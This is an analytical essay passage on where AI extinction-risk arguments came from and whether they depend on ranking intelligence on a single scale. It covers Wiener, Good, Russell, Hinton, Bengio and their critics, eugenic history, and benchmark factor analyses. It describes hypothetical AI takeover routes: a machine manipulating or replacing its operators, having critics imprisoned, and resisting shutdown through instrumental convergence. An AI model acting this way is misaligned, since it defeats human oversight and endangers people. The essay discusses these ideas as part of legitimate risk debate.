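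The mathematician Norbert Wiener, who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, gave a reason for the fear that did not depend on ranking intelligence. His argument in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960) began with a checkers program. The program scored each possible move by factors such as the pieces won or lost, and it adjusted the weight of each factor after reviewing past games. After 10 to 20 hours of this, it could beat its programmer, who no longer fully understood how it chose its moves.

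Wiener then imagined a similar machine in charge of launching nuclear weapons. Its makers would have to train it on war games, because enough real nuclear wars to learn from would have wiped out humanity. If the rules for winning the game differed from what the country really wanted, the machine might sacrifice the nation's survival to win on points. He also imagined a bottle factory owner who programs the factory for maximum output and goes bankrupt because it makes far more bottles than he can sell.

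Wiener thought people might fail to intervene because they wouldn't know in time that they needed to. He compared them to patients with a nerve disease whose muscles work but who fall over because they can't feel where their limbs are. He concluded that anyone who starts a machine that runs too fast to interrupt needs to check beforehand that its purpose is the one "which we really desire".

This is much closer to the modern argument, since it includes a mistaken objective, a loss of control and a catastrophe. But Wiener's machine doesn't resist being switched off. He came nearest to that idea when he compared intelligent machines to clever Greek slaves who managed their duller Roman masters, and said that complete intelligence and complete subservience don't go together. The comparison is the weakest part of the article, because a slave had purposes before anyone enslaved him, while a machine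 may have only those it acquires from its makers.

Wiener was already worried about this in 1949, when he wrote, in a passage Vice quotes, that every degree of independence given to a learning machine is "a degree of possible defiance of our wishes". *Man and Machine in the 1960s*, by the historian Sungook Hong (2004), connects Wiener's 1960 article with that decade's anxiety about automation and hydrogen bombs, and notes that cybernetics grew out of wartime work on aiming anti-aircraft guns. A critic could say that Wiener was projecting the arms race onto computers. That would be a reason to examine his argument closely, but it's a different origin from the one Gebru and Torres describe.

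Arthur Samuel, the IBM engineer who wrote the checkers program, replied to Wiener in *Science* that September. "A machine is not a genie," he wrote (quoted in Today in Science History's *Science Quotes by Arthur L. Samuel*). He argued that a machine has no will, and that any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's own or follow from them by rules the programmer specified. By his own account, his program learned in eight to ten hours to play better than he did, given only the rules, "a sense of direction" and an incomplete list of factors that might matter.

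Samuel's reply rebuts the comparison with slaves, but it doesn't answer the war game example. The machine in that example has no will of its own, and the problem is that it does exactly what its rules reward. To answer that, Samuel needed to show either that programmers can fully specify what they want or that they would notice the mistake in time.

Samuel was no more persuaded twenty years later, when he commented on a 1952 paper by Wiener in *The Future of Automatic Machinery* (Samuel, 1981). He said that Wiener had developed an "almost paranoid obsession" with automation and that Wiener's fears had proved largely unjustified. He also pointed out that in 1952 Wiener had been relaxed about computers because he thought they would always be very limited. So Wiener, like Hinton later, became alarmed after raising his estimate of what machines could do. Samuel was right that computers had done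 a great deal of good by 1981, but nobody had yet given one the kind of responsibility that worried Wiener.

I. J. Good, a British statistician, assembled most of the modern argument. He had worked with Turing on breaking German codes during the war, and the two used to discuss intelligent machines, so his worry doesn't count as independent of Turing's. Good had already described the intelligence explosion in a 1959 paper that Muehlhauser quotes. He wrote that the result could be utopia or the extermination of the human race, and that the important thing was to give the machines "the aim of serving human beings".

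The better-known version, Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), is more hopeful and opens by saying that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. People often quote his remark that it would be the last invention anyone need ever make. According to Barrat, in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, they usually leave out his condition that the machine be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

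Barrat traces the idea to Good's interest in artificial neural networks, particularly IBM's 1960 request that he evaluate the Perceptron, an early machine that learned to recognize simple patterns. The date can't be quite right, because the 1959 paper is already about perceptrons, but the technical origin is clear enough. In 1998, Good wrote that "survival" in his opening sentence should probably be "extinction", because international competition would prevent anyone from stopping the machines. Others had made the point about competition before him, including a writer named Cade, who argued in 1966 that countries would have to hand over decisions to machines or submit to countries that had.

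In 1970 Good also explained why switching off the machine might not work. It could recommend older men who weren't worried about losing their jobs as its operators, and later replace them with robots. It could have its critics ridiculed and eventually imprisoned.

| Part of the argument | Turing, 1951 | Wiener, 1960 | Good, 1959–1970 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machines surpass people | Yes | In speed and at some tasks | Yes, through an intelligence explosion |
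| A machine may have the wrong purpose | Not discussed | Yes, his main point | Yes, briefly |
| People can't stop it | Expects machines to take control, gives no reason | It acts too fast | It manipulates the people in charge |
| Humanity may die out | Not discussed | Yes, through nuclear war | Yes |

Good never explained why the machine would object to being switched off. The usual explanation today is instrumental convergence, the idea that staying on helps with almost any goal. Hints of it appear in fiction, including a 1977 novel about a computer worm that fakes its own death. But the computer scientist Steve Omohundro and then Bostrom worked it out as a general argument only from about 2008, when the movement was well established. This step, which Thorstad disputes most, therefore has less early independent support than any other.

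Good's influence on the movement is easy to document. Science fiction writer Vernor Vinge's 1993 essay *The Coming Technological Singularity*, which popularized the singularity, quotes Good's definition of an ultraintelligent machine at length. Later writers who repeat the intelligence explosion argument are passing on Good's argument, not confirming it.

Wiener may be a better case of convergence. *Norbert Wiener's Paper "Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation"*, a LessWrong post, expresses surprise at how closely his article matches what people on the site had been discussing. This suggests that at least some of them hadn't got the idea from him, though it doesn't show that Yudkowsky or Bostrom had never read him.

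These names also come from a timeline that Muehlhauser compiled while he ran Yudkowsky's institute. He was looking for people who had anticipated its concerns, so his list can't show what share of the people who thought hard about intelligent machines became worried. When the programmer Wei Dai questioned whether the history was worth the effort, Muehlhauser answered that it might help predict how often people reach such conclusions independently. To do that, he would also have needed to list the people who, like Samuel, considered the idea and dismissed it. His own impression was that the ideas had grown and changed as they passed "from mind to mind", which describes influence more than independent discovery.

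### Russell, Hinton and Bengio

Stuart Russell is the clearest example of someone who knew the movement and had his own reasons to worry. He and Peter Norvig wrote an AI textbook used by students around the world, and in its first edition, in 1995, they already asked what would happen if the field succeeded. According to TIME's *Stuart Russell*, the question came to preoccupy him in the 2010s. *AI and Uncertainty* reports that the idea that machines should help people realize their changing values, and not simply carry out an objective, came to him on the Paris Metro in 2014 while he was listening to a choral piece he was about to rehearse.

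Russell's technical reason for worry is a fault in how his own field designs systems. He explains in Aventine's *The Likelihood and Risks of Superintelligent Machines* that engineers usually specify an objective and build a machine to optimize it. A passenger going to the airport doesn't have to tell the taxi driver not to run anyone over, because both understand what else matters. A machine lacks that shared understanding, so it treats anything its makers left out as something they don't care about. Russell proposes making machines uncertain about what people want, so that the machines have a reason to ask.

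He thinks social media is already an example. Algorithms designed to keep people watching may have learned to make viewers' tastes more extreme, because extreme tastes are easier to predict. He offers this as one explanation among several for political polarization, and it needs better evidence than the interview gives.

By then Russell had plenty of contact with the movement. He joined the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in 2014 and endorsed Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* the same year. But his concern about objectives is essentially Wiener's. He quotes Wiener in his 2019 book, and he defends the concern with examples from ordinary engineering. He may owe more to Bostrom and Omohundro for the claim that a machine would resist being switched off.

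Geoffrey Hinton, who helped develop the neural networks behind current AI, left Google in May 2023. He told MIT Technology Review that he had "suddenly switched" his views on whether these systems would become more intelligent than people (quoted in Fortune, 2023).

Brown's *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI* sets out Hinton's reasons for concern. He had long thought that computer models were less powerful than the brain. Then he noticed that language models have far fewer connections than a brain but seem to know perhaps a thousand times as much as any one person. When one copy of a model learns something, copies on other computers can have it immediately, whereas a physicist has to spend months explaining quantum mechanics to a colleague. A model can also outlive its hardware, since its owners can run it on another machine. Turing had mentioned both advantages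 in 1951.

Hinton's work with neural networks gave him grounds for this part of his view that didn't depend on transhumanist writing. That work supports the premise that machines could surpass people, but it doesn't show that they would pursue harmful goals. To support that second claim, he said that a system able to set its own subgoals would soon find that gaining control helps with nearly everything else. Here he was repeating the instrumental convergence argument, which had been in circulation for fifteen years.

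Hinton had certainly encountered the worry before he changed his mind. A 2015 New Yorker profile of Bostrom describes the two men talking at a meeting in London. Hinton didn't expect human-level AI before 2070, but he said that less intelligent things had a poor record of controlling more intelligent ones. The Decoder (2023) quotes him saying almost the same thing about control eight years later. So Gebru is right that Hinton had been in contact with the movement, but that contact doesn't explain when he changed his mind. He already doubted that people could control such machines, and later came to expect them sooner. He was less certain about the outcome than headlines suggested, and told the University of Toronto, in *The Godfather in Conversation*, that "Nobody really knows what's going to happen".

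Yoshua Bengio's account is similar. He wrote in 2023 that ChatGPT had led him to shorten his estimate of the time until human-level AI from decades or centuries to perhaps five to twenty years. Like Hinton, he stressed that digital systems can pool what they learn. His essays that year on how an AI might go rogue draw openly on existing work about mistaken objectives and self-preservation. Bengio had his own reasons for thinking that powerful AI was close, but he largely took the argument that it would be dangerous from earlier work. He and Hinton have also been colleagues for decades, so it is less striking that they changed their minds within months of each other than it would be if they were strangers.

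### Scientists in China

Several prominent Chinese scientists have signed statements about losing control of AI. In October 2023, Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University, who won the Turing Award for his work on the theory of computation, and Ya-Qin Zhang, a former president of Baidu, joined Bengio and Russell in calling for international action to prevent uncontrolled AI development. Participants at a further meeting in Beijing in March 2024 proposed limits on AI systems, including that none should copy or improve itself without human approval or take steps to unduly increase its own power.

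These signatures show that the worry has spread well beyond California to people with little obvious stake in the Extropians' hopes, but they are poor evidence that anyone reached it independently. The Chinese and Western scientists wrote the statements together, and FAR AI, a safety research organization in Berkeley, helped arrange the meetings. The statements also use the movement's own term, "power seeking". Yao and Zhang may well have had their own reasons for signing, but we can't learn them from a joint statement. An essay that one of them wrote before the meetings, explaining how AI might escape control, would be stronger evidence than another signature.

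### Researchers who know the arguments and reject them

Hinton and Bengio shared the 2018 Turing Award with Yann LeCun, who thinks their worry is mistaken. In a 2019 article with the neuroscientist Anthony Zador, LeCun argued that people confuse intelligence with the wish to dominate. He argued that evolution gave humans and other social animals that wish because it helped them compete, and that an engineer has no reason to build it into a machine. Russell answered in a public exchange that year that a robot told to fetch coffee would have a reason to protect itself even without a survival instinct, because it can't fetch the coffee if it is switched off. LeCun replied that designers could add other objectives to restrain the robot and correct mistakes as they appeared.

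LeCun's point about evolution refutes the idea that a clever machine must want power for its own sake, but Russell wasn't assuming that. Their real disagreement was over whether engineers would find the mistakes while they could still fix them, and neither man had evidence about machines much more capable than those of 2019.

Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, doubts that the idea of a dangerous superintelligence is coherent. She argued in the New York Times in 2019 that a system clever enough to outwit humanity would also have the common sense to understand what people meant by a request. But a system could understand what people want and not act on it, as manipulative people do. Her objection is stronger against stories in which a superintelligence takes an instruction literally because it misunderstands what was meant. Bostrom's solar-system calculator is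 one of these, unless the machine understands its maker's intention and ignores it.

The most detailed dissent is *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, an essay in the magazine Noema by Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues. They wrote it after Hinton, Bengio and others signed a statement in May 2023 ranking AI extinction risk with pandemics and nuclear war. They argue that one species causes another's extinction by competing for the same resources, hunting it, or changing the environment, and that intelligence isn't the deciding factor. For example, when plants spread in the Late Devonian, they altered the atmosphere and probably helped to wipe out many animals more intelligent than they were.

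They argue that none of these routes is open to AI as it stands. It doesn't compete with people for resources, because people supply its power, chips and buildings. A superintelligence would realize that it depends on humanity, as people depend on plants for oxygen, and would try to keep people alive. It would need fully automated mines, factories, shipping and power stations to do without them. Building these would take a long time, and people would have a chance at each stage to see the danger and stop.

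Hinton starts from the same dependence, but he told Brown's audience that AI might keep people around for a while to run the power stations, "but after that, maybe not". Richards and colleagues have the better case for the near future, and their checkpoints are useful because anyone can watch for them. But a checkpoint helps only if people stop when they reach it, and a company that has automated nine-tenths of its supply chain will have strong reasons to automate the rest. To keep an AI from manipulating people into helping it, they suggest training the public and building tools, as is done for email fraud. That seems inadequate if the AI is much cleverer than the people doing the training.

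They don't want research on the subject to stop, but they object to calling it a global priority. They compare doing so to Pascal's wager on the existence of God, which is related to Pascal's mugging. Like Torres's objection, theirs depends on the probability really being tiny.

Three of the four authors work at Mila, the AI institute in Montreal that Bengio founded, and the fourth works at Google, Hinton's former employer. LeCun did postdoctoral research under Hinton. So people with similar training and access to the same systems have reached opposite conclusions about the risk. This counts equally against the idea that AI expertise naturally leads to alarm and the idea that contact with alarmed people does.

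Defenders of the argument haven't always treated such critics well. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023), in *AI Risk Skepticism*, collect many objections but classify them "by the type of mistaken thinking involved", which leaves no room for a sceptic to be right. One objection that deserved better came from the computer scientist Michael Littman, who said that designing safeguards for AGI before understanding it was like trying to engineer airbags before anyone had thought of cars. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy answer partly by pointing to the number of papers on AI safety, including one author's own. The existence of these papers doesn't show that their safeguards will fit the machines people eventually build.

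### How much a connected field's agreement is worth

Ahmed and colleagues (2023) described the people who work on AI safety as an epistemic community, a network of experts who share assumptions, methods and a view of what matters. *Whose Safety?* reports their findings that the community developed mainly outside universities, has its own terminology and reading list, and relies on overlapping funders. Roytburg and Miller (2026) used co-authorship records to map the divide between AI safety and AI ethics, the field concerned with harms such as discrimination. More than 80 per cent of collaborations were between researchers in the same field, so the people best placed to challenge the safety researchers' assumptions seldom write papers with them.

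*Whose Safety?* counted 69,290 papers from ten leading conferences and found that the share devoted to AI safety rose from 0.5 per cent in 2020 to 6.4 per cent in 2025. Its definition of safety covers work on interpreting and securing models, which someone could do without any view on extinction, and a growing field attracts people because it has jobs. The growth therefore doesn't show that thousands of researchers separately concluded that AI might kill everyone. However, 94 per cent of the safety papers used automated measurements, which outsiders can often repeat whatever they think of the authors.

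A formula that statisticians use for clustered surveys shows what shared assumptions do to a large number of opinions. If n people give estimates that are equally reliable, and the errors of any two have correlation ρ, then averaging them is as informative as averaging this many independent estimates:

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

With a correlation of 0.5, ten people count as 1.8 independent ones and a hundred count as 1.98, and the total never reaches two however many people are added. With a correlation of 0.1, a hundred people count as about nine. Nobody has measured the correlation for AI risk, and the formula doesn't show which direction the shared error runs in. The dissenters' opinions overlap too, since several of them have the same training and have worked for the same kinds of company.

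Funding is only one reason researchers might share a worry, and its effect depends on when it arrived. It can't have influenced Wiener or Good. Two decades before Open Philanthropy gave about $5.5 million to start his research centre at Berkeley in 2016, Russell was asking what would happen if AI succeeded. Hinton gave up a senior job at Google, partly because of his age and partly to speak freely. Bengio changed his mind in 2023, two years before he founded LawZero, a safety research organization backed by Jaan Tallinn and the Future of Life Institute. Later funding could make it harder for any of them to drop the worry, but it doesn't explain why they first became worried.

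Many younger researchers, by contrast, learned the argument in programmes the movement pays for, then took jobs that depend on the problem being serious. They may be right and may do excellent experiments, but their belief that AI could cause extinction adds very little evidence beyond the belief of the people who trained them.

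## Whether the argument depends on a single scale of intelligence

From Butler in 1863 to Hinton in 2023, people have given much the same warning, that something more intelligent than humanity may end up in charge of it. This seems to assume the scalar view of intelligence, that one can rank all minds on a single scale. Eugenicists did a great deal to popularize that view. If the AI risk argument needs this view, it shares a premise with eugenics, and critics have found a closer link than anything in Huxley's essays.

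### How intelligence became a way to rank people

The philosopher Stephen Cave (2020), in *The Problem with Intelligence*, argues that people have often used the idea of intelligence to justify ruling over others. Aristotle held that a man who lacks reason "is a slave by nature" and is better off with a master. For most of the next two thousand years, Europeans cared more about piety than intelligence, and kings claimed power by birth or from God. Aristotle's argument became useful again from the seventeenth century, when colonial powers wanted a reason to rule the people they had conquered.

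Galton's *Hereditary Genius* (1869) argued that mental ability is inherited and determines who succeeds. In 1905, the French psychologist Alfred Binet produced the first test resembling a modern IQ test, to find children who needed special education. He did not design it for fine rankings, but American psychologists in the eugenics movement used it for that. Lewis Terman of Stanford published an expanded version in 1916 and predicted that further research would find "enormously significant racial differences in general intelligence". During the First World War, the US Army tested 1.75 million recruits, and Carl Brigham of Princeton used the results to rank "Nordic" people at the top and Black Americans at the bottom. He later admitted that his analysis of inherited racial differences was baseless, but by then it had helped bring in much stricter immigration laws.

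Cave thinks this history may help explain the fear of superintelligence. In a culture that has long treated clever people as natural masters, he writes, "it is understandable that we fear intelligent machines will enslave us". He cites the researcher Kate Crawford's remark that the loudest voices in this debate belong to affluent white men. Claims about intelligence have traditionally justified their position, so they have the most to lose to something more intelligent, while people already oppressed by their supposed superiors might be less concerned.

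A survey could test that last suggestion, but Cave doesn't cite one. An explanation based on Western culture doesn't easily account for the Chinese scientists who signed statements about losing control of AI, although they may have picked up the worry from Western colleagues. And even if Cave is right about why the fear appeals to people, some of the reasons for it don't involve natural masters. Wiener's war machine, for example, was dangerous because its makers had trained it on the wrong rules.

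Cave wants people to notice that "intelligent" is a term of praise as well as a description, making it what philosophers call a thick concept. He doesn't want them to stop using the word, and he takes no side on the science of general intelligence. He says the misuse of the concept "does not impugn the entire psychometric enterprise".

One of Cave's examples is a 2014 article by Stephen Hawking, Tegmark, Russell and the physicist Frank Wilczek, which said that "everything that civilization has to offer is a product of human intelligence". Even Galton thought that achievement also took zeal and hard work. Cave quotes the psychologist Ian Deary, who says that intelligence tests don't measure creativity, wisdom, leadership or charisma. This is a problem for anyone who argues that a machine would take over simply because it was more intelligent. Taking over would require particular abilities,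 and a high score on an intelligence test doesn't guarantee all of them.

### What AI researchers took from psychologists

One widely used definition of machine intelligence comes from Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, and the computer scientist Marcus Hutter. Their paper *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (2007) gathers about seventy definitions from dictionaries, psychologists and AI researchers. Its sources include Terman; Arthur Jensen, who argued that racial gaps in IQ were partly genetic; and Herrnstein and Murray, who wrote *The Bell Curve*.

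In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), Legg and Hutter started from ten psychologists' definitions of intelligence and looked for what they had in common. Most described an individual who deals with an environment, succeeds at something, and adapts to new situations. Legg and Hutter therefore defined intelligence as an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". The ten include Binet's definition but not Terman's, "the ability to carry on abstract thinking", which Legg and Hutter dismissed because it only raises the question of what abstract thinking is.

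Legg and Hutter also quoted *Mainstream Science on Intelligence*, a statement by the psychologist Linda Gottfredson (1994). It called intelligence "a very general mental capability" that includes reasoning, planning, solving problems and learning from experience. The Wall Street Journal published it in December 1994, while critics were attacking *The Bell Curve*, and the statement supported much of what the book said about intelligence. Because 52 experts had signed it, Legg and Hutter considered its definition "fairly mainstream". But fewer than half of the 131 researchers Gottfredson invited had signed.

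After OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, "Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence", a Microsoft paper by Sébastien Bubeck and colleagues, argued that the model showed early signs of AGI. It cited Gottfredson's statement for its definition of general intelligence. *The General Intelligence of Robots* (2024), a blog post, points out this citation, calls the statement "appalling" for repeating debunked claims about race, and tells AI researchers to check their citations.

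That is fair advice, but the borrowed sentence contains no claim about race or heredity. If Microsoft's researchers had used a dictionary definition instead, GPT-4 would have performed just as well on their tests. It matters more whether AI researchers also adopted the idea that a single number can represent a mind's ability.

### Legg and Hutter's formula

Legg and Hutter did propose such a number. They didn't use IQ, which only compares a person with other people. Their measure is

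Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E

- π is the agent, which could be a program, an animal or a person.
- μ is an environment: anything that responds to the agent's actions with observations and rewards, such as a game or a maze.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, from 0 to 1.
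- K(μ) is the complexity of the environment: the length, in bits, of the shortest program that describes it.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight the environment gets, which halves with each extra bit.
- Υ, the Greek letter upsilon, is the agent's universal intelligence.

Legg and Hutter score an agent by a weighted sum of its performance in all environments, with the most weight on simple ones. They justify the weights by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. They argue that an intelligent agent should expect simple patterns, so a test should usually reward it for doing so. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects this use of Occam's razor.

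K also depends on the choice of language in which the program is written or, in technical terms, the reference machine that runs it. Suppose there are only two environments. Agent X scores 0.9 in the first and 0.1 in the second, while agent Y scores 0.2 and 0.8. If describing the first environment takes 3 bits on one reference machine and describing the second takes 5, the weights are 1/8 and 1/32. X then gets about 0.116 and Y gets 0.050. On another machine, where the first takes 5 bits and the second takes 3, X gets about 0.041 and Y about 0.106. Changing the reference machine therefore changes which agent is rated more intelligent, even though their scores in each environment stay the same.

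Legg and Hutter acknowledged that changing the machine could change the ranking, but expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents and simple machines. Eight years later, Leike and Hutter (2015) showed in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that the effect can be large. AIXI, a theoretical agent that gets the highest possible score on the original measure, scores close to the minimum under another choice of machine, while any ordinary program can score close to the maximum under a suitable choice. These machines give a large weight to an environment in which any agent that departs from one particular way of behaving gets no reward from then on. Leike and Hutter concluded that the measure is "entirely subjective".

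Their machines are contrived, and an ordinary machine may work well enough. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) turned the formula into a practical test by sampling random programs from one simple machine. The results were sensible and changed little when the machine was slightly modified. But the paper tried only one basic design, and it called the dependence on the machine perhaps the measure's "most worrying potential problem".

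Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025), in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, use Legg and Hutter's measure of universal intelligence as an example of presenting a choice about values as purely technical. Giving simpler environments more weight isn't obviously a moral or political choice, but they are right that somebody has to decide what counts as intelligence, since this can't be settled mathematically. Legg and Hutter nevertheless listed "objective" among the measure's virtues.

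The measure also has little to do with danger. Legg and Hutter judged that the chess computer Deep Blue has very low universal intelligence, lower than a simple program that records which actions have worked, yet Deep Blue could beat the world champion at chess. They also suggested that people might not score much higher than some learning algorithms, or might even score lower, because human brains are so specialized. A system could therefore rank above people and be harmless, or rank below them and be better at something that matters.

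### Whether AI systems' abilities rise together

A single scale would be less arbitrary if almost any reasonable set of tests ranked AI systems in the same order. To a large extent, the rankings do agree. The research group Epoch AI compared how models rank on different benchmarks, the standard tests of AI performance. A rank correlation of 1 means that two benchmarks put the models in exactly the same order. Across 17 benchmarks (its notes on method say 15), the median correlation between pairs was 0.73. It was 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as two mathematics tests, and 0.68 for pairs in different categories.

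Epoch AI also used principal component analysis, a way of summarizing many scores with fewer numbers. A small example shows how it works. Suppose four models take two tests:

| Model | Mathematics | Coding | Sum | Coding minus mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 20 | 40 | 0 |
| B | 40 | 60 | 100 | 20 |
| C | 60 | 40 | 100 | −20 |
| D | 80 | 80 | 160 | 0 |

The two sets of scores have a correlation of 0.8. Principal component analysis finds the weighted sum of the tests that captures the most variation between models. Here that is the plain sum, which accounts for 90 per cent of the variation. The second component, which must be uncorrelated with the first, is the difference between the scores and accounts for the other 10 per cent. One number therefore describes these models well, but it gives B and C the same score although B is much better at coding and C at mathematics.

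In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, the first component captured about half the variation in real scores on many benchmarks. Every benchmark had a positive weight in it, so a model that did well on one tended to do well on the others. The second component was much smaller and only borderline significant. Models scored high on it if they were good at carrying out tasks on a computer but worse at vision and advanced mathematics, and the five highest-scoring models were all versions of Anthropic's Claude. Most of the rest looked like noise.

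In 1904 the British psychologist Charles Spearman noticed this pattern in people. Those who did well on one mental test tended to do well on others, and he proposed a single underlying factor, g, for general intelligence. In human scores, the first component usually accounts for 40 to 60 per cent of the variation, according to *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026). So AI models resemble people in this respect, at least on the tests that companies and researchers have chosen to give them.

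But in 1916 another psychologist, Godfrey Thomson, showed that Spearman's pattern could arise without any general ability. Suppose there are ten unrelated abilities and each test draws equally on six of them. Any two tests must share at least two abilities, so their scores will correlate at one third or higher, and the analysis will find a general factor even though no general ability exists. *The General Intelligence of Robots* adds that L. L. Thurstone used the same data as Spearman to argue for seven separate abilities. Thurstone thought the method could produce only "the crudest first map of a new domain".

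Epoch AI distinguishes two possible explanations for why AI abilities improve together. In a "deep" world, a single underlying ability improves performance at everything. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, and companies improve them all because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both. Epoch AI considers Claude's distinctive profile slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic concentrated on coding and its models didn't become exceptional at mathematics as a side effect. The analysis dates from late 2025, so it leaves out more recent models.

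The correlations also partly reflect the passage of time. A model from 2019 is worse than one from 2025 at almost everything, so including both makes scores on any two benchmarks correlate. Epoch AI warns about this, and Krakauer tried to measure it. For 19 models with scores on the same five benchmarks, the first component accounted for 90 per cent of the variation. After he subtracted the improvement expected from each model's release date, it accounted for 77 per cent, so the general factor was weaker but still present. But adjusting for release date doesn't remove every such effect, since one company may spend far more on a model than another does in the same month.

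Krakauer also suggests that the factor weakened after companies introduced models that reason through a problem before answering. On four benchmarks, the first component's share of the variation fell from 92 per cent for models released between March 2023 and March 2024 to 64 per cent for those released from September 2024. But the later group contained only four models, too few to establish a trend. Ilić and Gignac's much larger study, *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, covered 591 models and found that a general factor explained about 66 per cent of the variation. According to Krakauer, they preferred to call this factor "achievement" rather than intelligence because it looked more like accumulated knowledge than an ability to solve new problems.

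The evidence justifies saying that one language model is generally more capable than another. It doesn't show that people and language models belong on the same scale, because these studies cover only language models that companies built in similar ways.

### Strange intelligence

Comparing people with machines is harder because their strengths and weaknesses differ so much. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, expect AI to remain "strange", meaning far better than people at some things, worse at others, and liable to make mistakes that hardly any person would make. They define intelligence much as Legg and Hutter do, but deny that anyone can turn it into a single number without arbitrary choices. One person could list every kind of task, weight them and calculate that a system has an intelligence of 3.56, while another could choose equally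 sensible weights and get a very different answer.

They also think it is anthropocentric to treat human intelligence as the standard. People can't hold much in working memory, detect electric fields or calculate a hundred digits of pi in their heads, and nearly all their plans would fail in the deep sea. People excuse their own weaknesses more readily than a machine's. An image classifier that mistakes a strawberry for a toy poodle looks stupid, but nobody concludes from optical illusions that humans lack general intelligence.

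This is a strong case against ranking all possible minds, but it doesn't rule out every comparison. If one system does better than another at every task on a list, it comes out ahead whatever weights one chooses. The list has to be limited, though, because Leike and Hutter also proved that across every environment a computer could simulate, no agent does at least as well as another in all of them and better in at least one. There is always some environment where the other agent does better. Anyone who says that AI will surpass people therefore has to specify the tasks.

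People who make AGI a goal often disagree about what it is. Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart (2024) compare their definitions in *Unsocial Intelligence*. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as systems that outperform people at "most economically valuable work", which leaves out much of what people value, including a lot of unpaid work. Another proposal is to test whether an AI could turn $100,000 into $1 million within months. Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak suggested testing whether a robot could make coffee in an unfamiliar American home. Only some definitions include physical skills. Each choice reflects a view about which abilities are worth having, so people who predict when AGI will arrive may not be predicting the same thing.

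Benchmarks involve similar choices. Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li (2023), in *Making Intelligence*, compare them with IQ tests. In both cases somebody decides which tasks matter, and the test then influences what people work on. Binet chose tasks that would identify children who were struggling at school. AI companies train models to do well on well-known benchmarks, which is another reason scores might rise together without a common cause. A general factor drawn from these benchmarks may also leave out abilities that matter for safety. For example, none of the benchmarks that count most in Epoch AI's first component tests how well a model can persuade people.

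### What the risk argument needs

The AI risk argument does not need a single scale of intelligence. Carlsmith's premises are about systems that outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, not at everything. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues report that Bostrom denies that superintelligence has to be "general". He often writes as if there were one scale, and Chilson and Schwitzgebel quote examples, but the main steps of his argument don't depend on it.

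Some popular versions of the argument do depend on a single scale. Hinton, for example, has often said that less intelligent things rarely control more intelligent ones. Cave's criticism is most effective against this remark, which assumes that intelligence is one quantity and that having more of it brings power. Human history gives little support for the second assumption. The cleverest people seldom rule, and those who do rule need allies, money, luck and the kind of charisma that Deary says intelligence tests don't measure.

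Bostrom's equation for an intelligence explosion is another example, since it needs a quantity that can grow. Chilson and Schwitzgebel point out that intelligence can't grow exponentially unless there is a scale to measure it on. Bostrom could replace intelligence with something narrower, such as how quickly AI systems make progress in AI research. Good's original argument came close to this, because it relied only on the ability to design machines. The narrower version avoids the problem of measuring intelligence, but it predicts less, because a machine that was brilliant at designing other machines might still be bad at persuading voters or running a company.

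Whether skill at research would bring those other abilities with it depends on whether the deep or the contingent explanation is right, and correlations between existing benchmarks can't settle that. If a single underlying ability drives everything, a company that trains a model only to write code may unintentionally make it good at manipulating people too. If the abilities are separate, each dangerous one has to be developed on its own, and a company or government could decide not to develop it. That would make the danger easier to control but wouldn't remove it, because companies have reasons to want systems that plan, persuade and do research, and might develop all three.

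An uneven system might have weaknesses that people could exploit, just as specially altered pictures can fool an image classifier. But people would have to find the weakness in time, and a system that could plan might get help from people or other software with tasks it did badly. Unevenness could also make danger harder to recognize. Chilson and Schwitzgebel discuss the philosopher Susan Schneider's warning that anyone who waits for a machine resembling a normal adult as a sign that superintelligence is close may miss its approach. A system could still be failing at simple tasks when it began to outclass everyone at the important ones.

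The argument also contradicts the old idea that intelligence makes someone fit to rule. Aristotle thought that people with superior minds ought to be masters, and eugenicists used intelligence to decide who was worthy to have children. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal. His best-known example is a machine that wants only to fill the world with paperclips and is extremely good at it. If the thesis is right, a more intelligent being has no better claim to rule, and its intelligence is no reason to trust it. The thesis is stated in terms of levels of intelligence, but it doesn't need them, because having any set of abilities, such as planning, persuasion and research, doesn't make a system's goals good either.

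Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart object that this treats intelligence as only skill at achieving goals, when it could also include the ability to judge which goals are worth pursuing. On that definition, which is reasonable, the paperclip machine would be less intelligent than it looks but just as dangerous. Thorstad's expectation that a capable system would pick up some morality from its training is a more serious challenge. The orthogonality thesis is only a claim about what is possible, so it can't rebut his view of what is likely.

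The thesis is also compatible with ranking people by intellect, as Bostrom did in his 1996 email, but it does separate the fear of AI from the ideology that Cave describes. Someone who believed that the most intelligent should rule would have reason to obey a superintelligence rather than fear it. Among today's futurists, the closest to that attitude are those who would be glad to see superior machines replace humanity. Yudkowsky once held a similar view, but gave it up when he began to think that AI was dangerous.

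## Specification gaming as evidence anyone can reproduce

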